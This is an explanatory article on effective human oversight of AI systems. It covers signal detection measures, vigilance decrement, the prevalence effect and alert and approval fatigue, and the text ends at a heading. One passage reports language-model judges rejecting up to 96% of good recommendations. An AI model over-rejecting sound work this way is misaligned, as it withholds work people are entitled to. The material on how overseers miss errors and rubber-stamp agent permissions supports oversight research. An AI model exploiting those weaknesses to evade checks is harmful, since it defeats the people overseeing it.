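# What makes a human overseer of an AI system effective

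## What a human overseer does and how to judge the result

A human overseer of an AI system watches the system, notices when it is wrong, and corrects or stops it. Radiologists do this when they check a diagnostic tool, and recruiters do it when they check a program that ranks applicants. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight is useful because AI systems make mistakes and a person might catch some of them. Whether the overseer does catch them depends on their attention, expertise and time, the number of alerts, and whether they have the power to stop the system.

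A hospital might use an AI tool that reads CT scans of the head, marks suspicious regions and gives the probability of an acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull). One night the tool gives a low probability to a scan that shows a small bleed. The radiologist on duty opens the scan together with the tool's output (monitoring). She notices a pale sliver along the bone that the tool has not marked (detection). She considers whether it is blood or a scanner artefact, and what happens to the patient if the tool is wrong (judgement). Then she changes the report and rings the ward, because noticing the bleed helps the patient only if the correction reaches the staff there (intervention).

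Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also use a haemorrhage tool of this kind as an example, but with several people overseeing it. In real-time oversight, the radiologist corrects single readings as they come in. In systemic oversight, a clinical safety officer checks data from many cases for signs that the tool's performance is drifting, and developers may retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The extra layers exist because some errors can't be seen in a single scan, such as the tool missing more bleeds in one group of patients than in another.

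Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them; a colleague who happens to glance at the screen does not count. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

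Oversight is effective if it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm from an AI system compared with the natural baseline, which is the same system running without an overseer. Oversight can meet this standard even if the hospital shouldn't have bought the tool. Suppose radiologists alone would miss 5 bleeds in 100, the tool alone would miss 15, and radiologists checking the tool miss 10. The oversight is effective because it reduces misses from 15 to 10, but patients were better off when radiologists worked without the tool.

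Gaube and colleagues list three aims for an overseer, in increasing order of difficulty. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do: the tool crashes and the radiologist reads the scans unaided. Error detection is harder, because the system carries on as if nothing were wrong and the person has to spot the bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the overseer to override the errors and also leave the good outputs alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone. (The order is a rough one. A driver with two seconds to take the wheel from a self-driving car has only a handover to manage, and probably a worse job than someone checking invoices.)

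A simple example shows why synergy is hard to achieve. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article on the psychology of the subject, describes an imaginary medical tool called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases and is overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who overrides DocBot at every disagreement ends up at 80%, which is worse than DocBot alone. To do better than 90%, the doctor has to tell the disagreements in which DocBot is wrong from the more numerous ones in which the doctor is wrong. The article also reports that, in research on tasks where AI outperforms people, adding a person tends to lower the accuracy of the AI's decisions. An overseer who lowers accuracy can still reduce harm by preventing a few grave errors while introducing many trivial ones, so the definition of effectiveness has to refer to harm.

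### What the overseer needs

Defining effective oversight by its results lets us tell that oversight failed, but not why. To help explain failures, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The group, which includes computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, starts by asking what a person must have to reduce a risk.

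One condition for effective oversight is causal power, which means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that recommends university applicants, the overseer's ability to disregard the recommendation may be enough. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only look like control, such as a stop button that does not work or a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.

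The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it. The radiologist has to know what a bleed looks like, what the tool's probability score means, and what will happen if she overrides the tool. Her knowledge may have gaps, as long as she can still recognize the risk and choose an action that reduces it.

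Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and then carry it out. A drunk or severely sleep-deprived overseer lacks it. So does an alert, sober person whose job is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander; their example is someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Self-control in this sense depends as much on job design as on the person's character.

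Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the other interests involved. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, but makes things worse. A more ordinary case is a personnel manager who must keep an AI hiring tool fair and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when fairness would mean inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

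Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list of conditions. They treat it as something that helps an overseer meet the conditions, not as a further requirement.

They admit that "sufficient" power or knowledge is vague, but defend the vagueness because a chatbot and an insulin pump need different levels of control, and effectiveness comes in degrees. That seems right, but it means nobody can tell from the four conditions alone whether an overseer has enough of each. The only way to find out is to look at how much harm the person prevents. The conditions work better as a checklist for finding what was missing when oversight did not work. Several may fail together from one cause. For instance, time pressure can deprive a person of knowledge, because there are only seconds to read the warning, and of power, because the chance to override passes before anyone could press the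 button.

### The chain from error to averted harm

The steps of the radiologist's night also give a way to put numbers on oversight. For any one harmful error, the overseer averts the harm only if every step succeeds:

P(harm averted) = P(reviewed) × P(detected) × P(decides to act) × P(action works in time)

Each probability is conditional on the step before it. For example, P(detected) is the chance that the overseer notices the error, given that they reviewed the output.

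In this invented example, a radiologist looks at 90% of the scans in which the tool has missed a bleed. She notices the bleed in 60% of those scans and decides to override the tool in 80% of the cases she notices. Her correction reaches the ward soon enough to help the patient 70% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.30, so her review helps about 30 of every 100 patients whose bleeds the tool missed.

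None of the four numbers looks alarming by itself, but together they mean that 70% of the harm still occurs. Even if the radiologist noticed every bleed in every scan she looked at, the share of harm averted would rise only to 0.50, because unread scans, hesitation and late corrections would still allow harm. To avert 90% of the harm with four equally good steps, each step would have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

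Human review of an AI system's output deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because an organisation can truthfully record work as reviewed even when the checking was ineffective. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with expertise in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

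An overseer can be sure an output is wrong and still let it stand. Sterz and colleagues suggest this may happen, for example, when overseers have to file a report after each override and expect to have no good explanation to put in it.

The formula works only if its probabilities describe the same errors in the same conditions, but in practice they tend to come from different sources. Suppose the hospital sends a radiologist only the scans on which the tool reports low confidence, and these make up 90% of all scans. The errors the tool makes with high confidence are then all in the other 10%, which no radiologist reviews, so the share of errors that get a review may be far below 0.9. Similarly, a detection rate measured in a quiet test room may not apply to scans reviewed at four in the morning.

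The chain also covers only the benefits of oversight. Overseers sometimes replace correct outputs with wrong ones, and a fair assessment has to subtract that harm from the benefits.

### Telling errors apart, and being ready to object

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, which they define to include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. (Detecting unfairness requires someone to first choose a standard of fairness.) They analyse detection using signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception in experiments that asked listeners whether a faint tone was present.

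In signal detection theory, an AI system's mistake can be treated as the "signal" that the overseer tries to detect. Each output seems wrong to the overseer to some degree. Errors seem more wrong on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. A graph of how wrong the outputs seem would therefore show two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for errors. The overseer objects whenever the impression of wrongness passes a certain threshold.

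Two rates describe what happens. The catch rate H (the "hit rate" in the theory) is the share of the system's errors that the overseer detects. The false alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly flags or overrides. From these two rates one can work out two properties of the overseer:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and is zero when the overseer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, which represents how much evidence of error the overseer needs before objecting. It is zero when the threshold lies where the curves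 cross, positive when the overseer is reluctant to object, and negative when the overseer objects readily.

Two hypothetical reviewers each check the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. The strict reviewer catches 80% of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct outputs. The lenient reviewer catches 50% of the errors and overrides 1.7% of the correct outputs.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
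|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (H) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Errors caught, of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 25 |
| Needless overrides, of 950 correct outputs | 95 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs left at the end | 105 | 41 |

The two reviewers are equally good at telling right from wrong, with a d' of about 2.1 each. The strict reviewer looks much more skilled by catch rate alone only because they need less evidence before they object.

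The bottom row shows how many outputs end up wrong if overriding an error corrects it and overriding a correct output makes it wrong. With no overseer, 50 outputs would be wrong. The strict reviewer leaves 105 wrong, and the lenient reviewer leaves 41. If all mistakes were equally bad, the hospital would do better with no reviewer than with the strict one.

Mistakes are rarely equally harmful. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* notes that when an AI system checks pills in a pharmacy, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a missed error could mean that a patient gets the wrong medicine. Judging a reviewer therefore requires comparing the harm from a missed error with the harm from a needless override. The strict reviewer prevents 40 errors but makes 95 needless overrides, and so does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than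 about 2.4 times as harmful as a needless override. The strict reviewer also catches 15 more errors than the lenient one but makes 79 more needless overrides, and so is the better of the two only if a missed error is more than about 5.3 times as harmful. The strict reviewer is clearly better if a missed error is an undetected brain haemorrhage and a needless override is a second look at a healthy scan. If an override means cancelling someone's operation, the lenient reviewer could be better.

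There is also a best threshold for any given pair of costs. The overseer should object when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from an error as from a correct output, where

β = (correct outputs / errors) × (cost of a needless override / cost of a missed error)

With 950 correct outputs and 50 errors, the first fraction is 19. The strict reviewer's threshold corresponds to a β of 1.6, which is right if a missed error is about 12 times as bad as a needless override. The lenient reviewer's β is 9.5, which is right if a missed error is about twice as bad. Neither threshold is wrong in itself. Somebody has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and if the organisation never tells its overseers, each of them has to guess.

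This happened in radiology well before AI. In 1949 L. H. Garland, then president of the Radiological Society of North America, pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) attributes part of the disagreement to radiologists using different criteria. The remedy was to instruct them to go through all the images with a low threshold, then go back over the suspicious ones with a high one. If the problem had been low sensitivity, changing the threshold would only have traded one kind of mistake for the other, and the radiologists would have needed better images or better training.

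*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses how to test people who check AI-assisted work, points out that scoring only the catch rate rewards suspicion. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an experiment with AI overseers instead of human ones. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught more than 99% of the bad recommendations, but the most suspicious model also rejected 58% of the good ones. That share rose to 96% when each recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully the assistant had checked it. People may react differently to such accounts, but a human overseer's catch rate also means very little without the false alarm rate, the share of good work they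 reject.

Overall accuracy is not a safer measure. The lenient reviewer in the table finishes with 95.9% of outputs correct and the strict one with 89.5%, while a person who approves everything unread scores 95%. Accuracy can also stay the same when the criterion changes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some had no help, some explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation, and the rest saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those without help, so they accepted a theme on weaker evidence. Because participants were looking for themes rather than AI errors, the experiment doesn't measure how well people catch an AI's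 mistakes. It does show that changing the interface can change which mistakes people make without noticeably changing how many they make.

The two formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d' changes with the criterion and no longer measures sensitivity alone. Stanislaw and Todorov say that the assumption of equal width is often doubtful, and that checking it requires overseers to rate how sure they are, because yes-or-no answers aren't enough. A small sample can also make d' impossible to compute. A reviewer who catches five errors out of five has a catch rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a hit and one extra trial, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. This makes d' computable, but five errors are still little evidence for judging anyone, and collecting enough is a separate problem.

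### A person in the room, and a person to blame

Having a human present does not determine any of these quantities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

Most studies of human oversight of AI find that people feel more comfortable when a human is involved. In-Mind gives the example of two hypothetical hospitals that use DocBot. One carries out its treatment plans automatically, and in the other a doctor reviews them first. Patients may assume that the doctor can explain or change the plan. If the doctor can do neither, patients trust the second hospital more but are no safer there. Laux writes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that oversight can give a false sense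 of security if people systematically fail at it. This could leave the public worse off than having no overseer, because a hospital that trusts its safety check may use the tool on riskier cases or skip other precautions.

An overseer may also be useful to an organisation mainly as someone to hold responsible. Gaube and colleagues describe cases in which the overseer becomes a scapegoat, taking the blame for a failure in place of the designers or the organisation. This may often be unfair, because arrangements that put a human into an AI system's decisions frequently fail for technical reasons outside that person's control (*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, 2025).

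According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for averting a risk exactly when that person has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective overseer has all three, as well as fitting intentions. So an organisation cannot take away an overseer's means of doing the job and still blame them for failing at it. If the radiologist had no way to change the report, or if the 15 seconds allowed was too little time for anyone to see the bleed, whoever set up the job that way is morally responsible for the missed bleed, provided they knew enough and could have done otherwise. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying this directly to law, where definitions of responsibility differ between fields and countries.

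## Attention over time and the search for rare errors

An overseer has to pay attention to notice an error, and attention is hard to sustain. People who watch for infrequent signals catch fewer of them as time goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Research on sustained attention began with radar in the Second World War. British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, these observers were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

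Mackworth's "Clock Test" of 1948 imitated the radar operator's job. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move one step around a blank white circle each second. They had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 steps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

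Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. Participants who rested for half an hour after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. Another group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply once it came. A further group heard in advance that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should expect more signals then. The warning made no difference. The phone call may therefore have helped by interrupting the task rather than by encouraging participants.

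Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of people watching for simple visual signals. The share of signals they caught fell by about 10 percentage points on average. Half of that drop came within 15 minutes and almost all of it within about 35, so someone watching for two hours would spend most of that time near the lower rate.

These figures are rough. Few of the studies had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, so Teichner used the best result from the first half hour as the starting point. Some studies reported only averages over 20 or 30 minutes, which can hide an early drop. The average also leaves out tasks in which people had to follow a continuously sweeping clock hand, where losses were much larger. Teichner attributed the extra loss to tired eyes.

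### Why the catch rate falls

A falling catch rate can have several causes. The overseer may have become worse at telling errors from correct outputs (lower sensitivity), may want more evidence before objecting (a stricter criterion), or may have stopped looking for a while (a lapse). Suppose a reviewer starts a shift catching 80% of errors and wrongly flagging 10% of correct outputs, and an hour later catches only 60% of errors. The reviewer's new false alarm rate would help to identify the cause.

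| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2.12 | 0.81 |
| Not looking for a quarter of the time | 0.60 | 0.075 | 1.69 | 0.59 |

The reviewer in the bottom row detects errors as well as ever while paying attention, but misses every error that passes during a lapse. In the calculation, this looks like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, warns that lapses are difficult to distinguish from that mixture.

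The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen probably needs a rest, a slower stream of outputs, or a display that makes errors stand out. If the reviewer's criterion has become too strict, the organisation should explain how common errors are and how serious it is to miss one. A clearer display won't solve that problem. A reviewer who has stopped looking needs interruptions or a different job.

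Psychologists have disagreed about the main cause since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion became stricter during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that their sensitivity fell. The findings may conflict partly because the tasks were different. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman asked some people to listen for a tone hidden in bursts of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only among people who had to remember the loudness, and only when the sounds came 30 times a minute instead of 15. The criterion became stricter in every group.

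See and colleagues (1995) later found that sensitivity fell more often than this. They pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions, and sensitivity fell in most of those conditions. The average effect size (the drop in sensitivity from the first period to the last, divided by a measure of random variation) was 0.73.

Pace mattered most in two kinds of task. When people compared a sight or sound with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from an effect size near zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they judged symbols, such as digits, with everything they needed in view, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In other tasks, a faster pace made the loss slightly smaller. For an overseer who checks a fast stream of images, this suggests putting a reference image beside each output, so that the overseer doesn't have to remember what a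 normal image looks like.

Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may be a statistical artefact. Most people in these experiments raise almost no false alarms, so if they become more reluctant to respond, their catch rate drops but their false-alarm rate can't fall much further. The calculated sensitivity therefore drops too. Thomson and colleagues (2016) tested this by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other creatures, which people more easily mistook for targets. When they compared responses to only the targets and these decoys, people still became more reluctant to respond, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

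That doesn't settle the question for every task. McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared people's responses to signals of different strengths early and late in a watch, and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses later on. Other researchers applied the same method to a large earlier data set and found lapses where there had appeared to be a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that it would be wrong to dismiss sensitivity losses altogether, and recommends repeating comparisons like See's with methods that avoid the artefacts. If overseers' catch rate falls, an organisation should check for lapses and a stricter criterion before concluding that the overseers can no longer see the errors.

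### Rival explanations

Signal detection theory describes the decline but doesn't explain it. According to resource theory, watching uses up particular mental resources faster than they recover. According to underload theories, people get bored by the monotony, their minds wander, and they stop processing what is in front of them.

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested resource theory on 266 students. The students watched small ovals flash on a screen and pressed a key when one appeared 25 mm from the centre instead of 20 mm. After almost two minutes, some students rested while a message showed how long was left, some switched to watching for the letter O among Ds and backwards Ds, and the others carried on with the ovals. The interruption lasted less than two minutes, after which all the students watched the ovals.

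Sensitivity rose slightly after the rest, from 0.915 to 0.931 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.910 to 0.886 after the letter task and from 0.908 to 0.883 in the group that carried on. This supports resource theory, because people recovered during the countdown even though it was hardly more interesting than a new task. But the differences are small, and *The vigilance decrement* notes that this measure of sensitivity, called A', also changes with the criterion. Response times also fit resource theory. They rose by 18 milliseconds after the rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 without an interruption.

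A third explanation is that the overseer's priorities change. Kurzban and colleagues (2013) argued that attending to one thing has an opportunity cost, because the same mental capacity can't be used for something else. As the watch goes on and little happens, thinking about other things starts to seem more worthwhile. On this view, the overseer can still watch but has less and less reason to. Higher stakes should then help, although the stakes were already very high for the radar observers.

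Expectations explain the stricter criterion more directly. In 1978 A. Craig looked at 30 published studies and found that people tended to begin by reporting more signals than there were, then brought their responses closer to the true number. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, describes a "vicious circle" that could push this adjustment too far. A person who becomes more cautious about reporting signals misses weak ones, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still. An overseer of an AI system is especially vulnerable to this, because every error they miss looks to them like a correct output.

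*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation accounts for all the findings. Each explanation is partly right, and several causes probably operate at once, in proportions that depend on the situation. Jumping spiders also detect fewer targets over time, and caffeine reduces their decline, so the causes can't all be specific to people bored at work.

### Watching automation

Many laboratory tasks include dozens of signals, but an overseer of a reliable system may face only one failure in a whole session. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman studied this case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation had to notice an automated system's single failure, and they were more likely to notice it if it came early in a half-hour session than late.

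Supervising a self-driving car is a similar job. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had people sit at the wheel of a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch the road for hazards. The participants' detection rate fell steeply during the drive, and their reactions slowed. They also found the job demanding and stressful, although the car did the driving. This fits resource theory better than the idea that watching is too easy.

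When people have several things to do, the decline can start later. In one simulation, 131 students spent two hours supervising four drones. One of their tasks was to check whether the automation had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked only slightly different from friendly ones. When the automation's recommendations were right 60% of the time, the students' accuracy held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell for the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because they could tell the session was almost over. The decline was milder when the automation was right 87% of the time. The students' performance also held up better on an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map.

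In the tank task, the students accepted the automation's recommendations less often as time went on, even when it was usually right and agreeing would have saved effort, so fatigue did not make them rely on it more. People who review AI-written code for hours at a time may also catch fewer errors as a session goes on.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long someone has been watching, it can affect an overseer who has just started.

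The best-known demonstration is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner. They asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1 screen in 100 did.

People seem to need more evidence before they report something rare. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. A larger disc appeared in as few as 2% of rows for some people and as many as 36% for others. According to *The vigilance decrement*, people caught more of the targets when targets were common, but they also raised more false alarms. Both rates rise together like this when people lower their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before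 they report a target.

Up to a point they are right to. The best threshold, β, rises as errors become rarer. The corresponding criterion is

c = ln(β) / d'

Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 2.12 and a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override. If half of the outputs are wrong, β is 0.1, and the best threshold catches 98% of the errors but also flags about half of the correct outputs. If 1 output in 100 is wrong, β is 9.9, and the best threshold catches only 49% of the errors. A lower threshold would catch more, but the extra needless overrides would do more harm than the extra catches would prevent.

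So a reviewer can miss half of the errors while working as they should. At an error rate of 1 in 100, this reviewer should catch 80% of errors only if missing an error is about 62 times as bad as overriding a correct output. If the organisation wants a high catch rate for rare errors, it has to tell reviewers that misses are that much worse and accept the false alarms, or else help them tell errors from correct outputs more reliably. Telling reviewers to be careful doesn't explain how to weigh misses against false alarms or make errors easier to recognise.

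Professionals show the effect too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The readers had the same kind of expertise and saw the same images, so most of the gap probably comes from what they expected to find and how they were working.

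This also means a test can overstate how well an overseer catches errors. If a hospital tests its radiologists on scans half of which contain an AI error, they will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do in routine work.

### Do trained people do better at real work?

A common objection to this research is that experiments on students watching clocks tell us little about professionals. Real work is more varied, people have practised it for years, and they can usually look away for a moment. In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as a lone person watching for rare signals over a long period, and looked for them in 69 tasks from research on driving. Tasks that were part of normal driving had only 36% of the features on average, which gives the objection some support. The real overlap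 could be higher, because the published descriptions left another 46% of the features unspecified.

Experience also appears to help. Gawron reports that newly trained operators show a much greater decline than experienced ones, even though they seem more motivated. This is probably because trainers show them many signals in a short time, so they start the real job expecting far more signals than there are. In a 1981 laboratory study, Fisk and Schneider found that people who had practised a detection task until it became automatic performed steadily throughout a session.

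Performance on complex work sometimes doesn't decline over time either. In the 1960s, J. A. Adams and colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources of signals for several hours, and detection fell little or not at all. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out that these people still missed many signals. A detection rate that stays steady may have been low from the start.

Evidence from workplaces counts against the stronger form of the objection. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review that found performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and water safety tasks. Lifeguards can become worse at detection after only five minutes of continuous watching. The decline affects more and less experienced lifeguards differently, but experience does not eliminate it.

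Sharpe and colleagues overstate their result when they say that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. They base this on partial eta squared, which often exceeded 0.70 in the studies. In experiments that test the same people repeatedly, this statistic leaves out the stable differences between people, so a high value doesn't mean that time matters more than who is watching. It also doesn't measure how many extra errors people missed.

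The evidence suggests that the classic experiments overstate how fast skilled people's performance declines in varied work, but it does not suggest that they are immune. The objection is weakest for an overseer who watches a reliable AI system and has little else to do, because that job closely resembles Mackworth's clock. The prevalence effect is harder to dismiss than the decline over time, since Evans and colleagues found it in radiologists doing their normal work.

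### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Even a short rest can improve detection. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour, and Helton and Russell's students improved after less than two minutes. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes as they watched a clock-like dial, which greatly reduced the decline in their detection. Short, frequent breaks may therefore be better for an overseer than one long break in the middle of a shift, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

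A break should have a known end. Helton and Russell point out that people who don't know when a break will end may spend it watching for the signal to resume, which is another vigilance task. An overseer who must respond to the system's alarms during a break has the same problem.

Rotating people between jobs is a less certain remedy. It should help if the new job makes different demands, but switching to the letter task did not restore the students' sensitivity to the ovals. An organisation that rotates its overseers between the dashboards of different AI systems may be varying their work without giving them rest. Rotating them into work that doesn't involve watching for rare events would probably help more.

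According to Sharpe and colleagues, ergonomics has no agreed, research-based limit on how long a person should monitor continuously before a break. Teichner's average suggests that an hour would be too long, since almost all of the loss occurs in the first 35 minutes. For lifeguards, even 15 minutes may be too long. An organisation can find its own limit by comparing catch rates at different points in a shift, if it knows which outputs were wrong.

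Feedback can also reduce or eliminate the decline, as Mackworth found when he told participants how they were doing. It counters the vicious circle, because people who learn about their misses stop believing there was nothing to find. Gawron notes that feedback is difficult to provide outside the laboratory. Someone has to know the right answer, and an organisation that already knew which outputs were wrong wouldn't need the overseer. Airport security solves this problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners can learn at once whether they missed one.

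Realistic training has a similar purpose, but it involves a trade-off. Gawron reports that new operators' performance declines less if signals are as rare in training as they will be at work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later caught more of them, whether signals were then common or rare. These findings can both be true if training with frequent signals makes people readier to respond, so that their catch rate starts higher and has more room to fall. Trainers should therefore look at how many errors people catch over the whole shift, not just whether the rate stays level.

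Sharpe and colleagues write that stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil can substantially reduce the decline but don't remove it. Adding a second overseer doesn't guarantee vigilance either. Gawron cites an analysis of mid-air collisions that found lapses of vigilance by both the pilot and the air traffic controller. Two people who watch the same quiet screen for the same two hours are likely to tire together, and each may assume the other is looking. Staggering their breaks would at least mean one of them has rested recently.

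## Alert fatigue and approval fatigue

The radar observers had too little to respond to, whereas many overseers work with a system that interrupts them dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always for something that turns out not to matter. Alert fatigue means responding less to warnings after many have proved false or irrelevant. Approval fatigue means approving requests without examining them after many routine ones.

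Suppose a doctor prescribes two drugs, and her software warns that they can interact. She dismisses the warning because she saw it for the same patient last month. Now suppose a programmer is working with an AI agent, a program that can change files and run commands on his computer. The agent asks for permission to run a command, as it has 40 times since lunch, and he clicks "yes". In both cases, the quickest click lets the action go ahead. But the doctor's software shows an alert only when a rule flags something suspicious, while an agent may ask about every command of a certain kind. Dangerous commands can therefore be even rarer among permission requests than dangerous prescriptions are among alerts.

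Both problems differ from the vigilance decrement. A person whose vigilance has declined misses an error that nothing pointed out, while a person with alert fatigue gets the warning and dismisses it. A phone call in the middle of the watch helped Mackworth's participants, but another interruption is unlikely to help a doctor who already sees dozens of alerts a day. The prevalence effect can make alert fatigue worse, because true warnings are rare among the false ones. Approval fatigue also differs from deferring to a suggestion because a machine made it. The programmer has stopped reading the commands, so he may have no opinion about whether they are right.

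### Why most alerts are false

Suppose software checks 1,000 prescriptions, 10 of which are dangerous. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones (9) and 10% of the 990 safe ones (99). Doctors see 108 alerts, of which only 9, or about 8%, are true.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of prescriptions that are dangerous. H and F are the catch rate and false alarm rate of the software, not of the doctor. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

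| Per 1,000 prescriptions | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Software detects every danger | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| False alarm rate falls to 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 10% of prescriptions are dangerous | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Catching every dangerous prescription would hardly help, because the false alerts come from the 990 safe ones. To make alerts believable, designers have to reduce the false alarm rate. If they do this by raising the software's alert threshold, it will miss more dangerous prescriptions.

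A doctor who dismisses all 108 alerts unread is right 92% of the time but stops none of the dangerous prescriptions. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that people may instead use probability matching, responding to signals about as often as they warrant it. That would be little better here, because a doctor who accepted a random 8% of the alerts would stop, on average, fewer than one of the 10 dangerous prescriptions.

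### Overrides in hospitals

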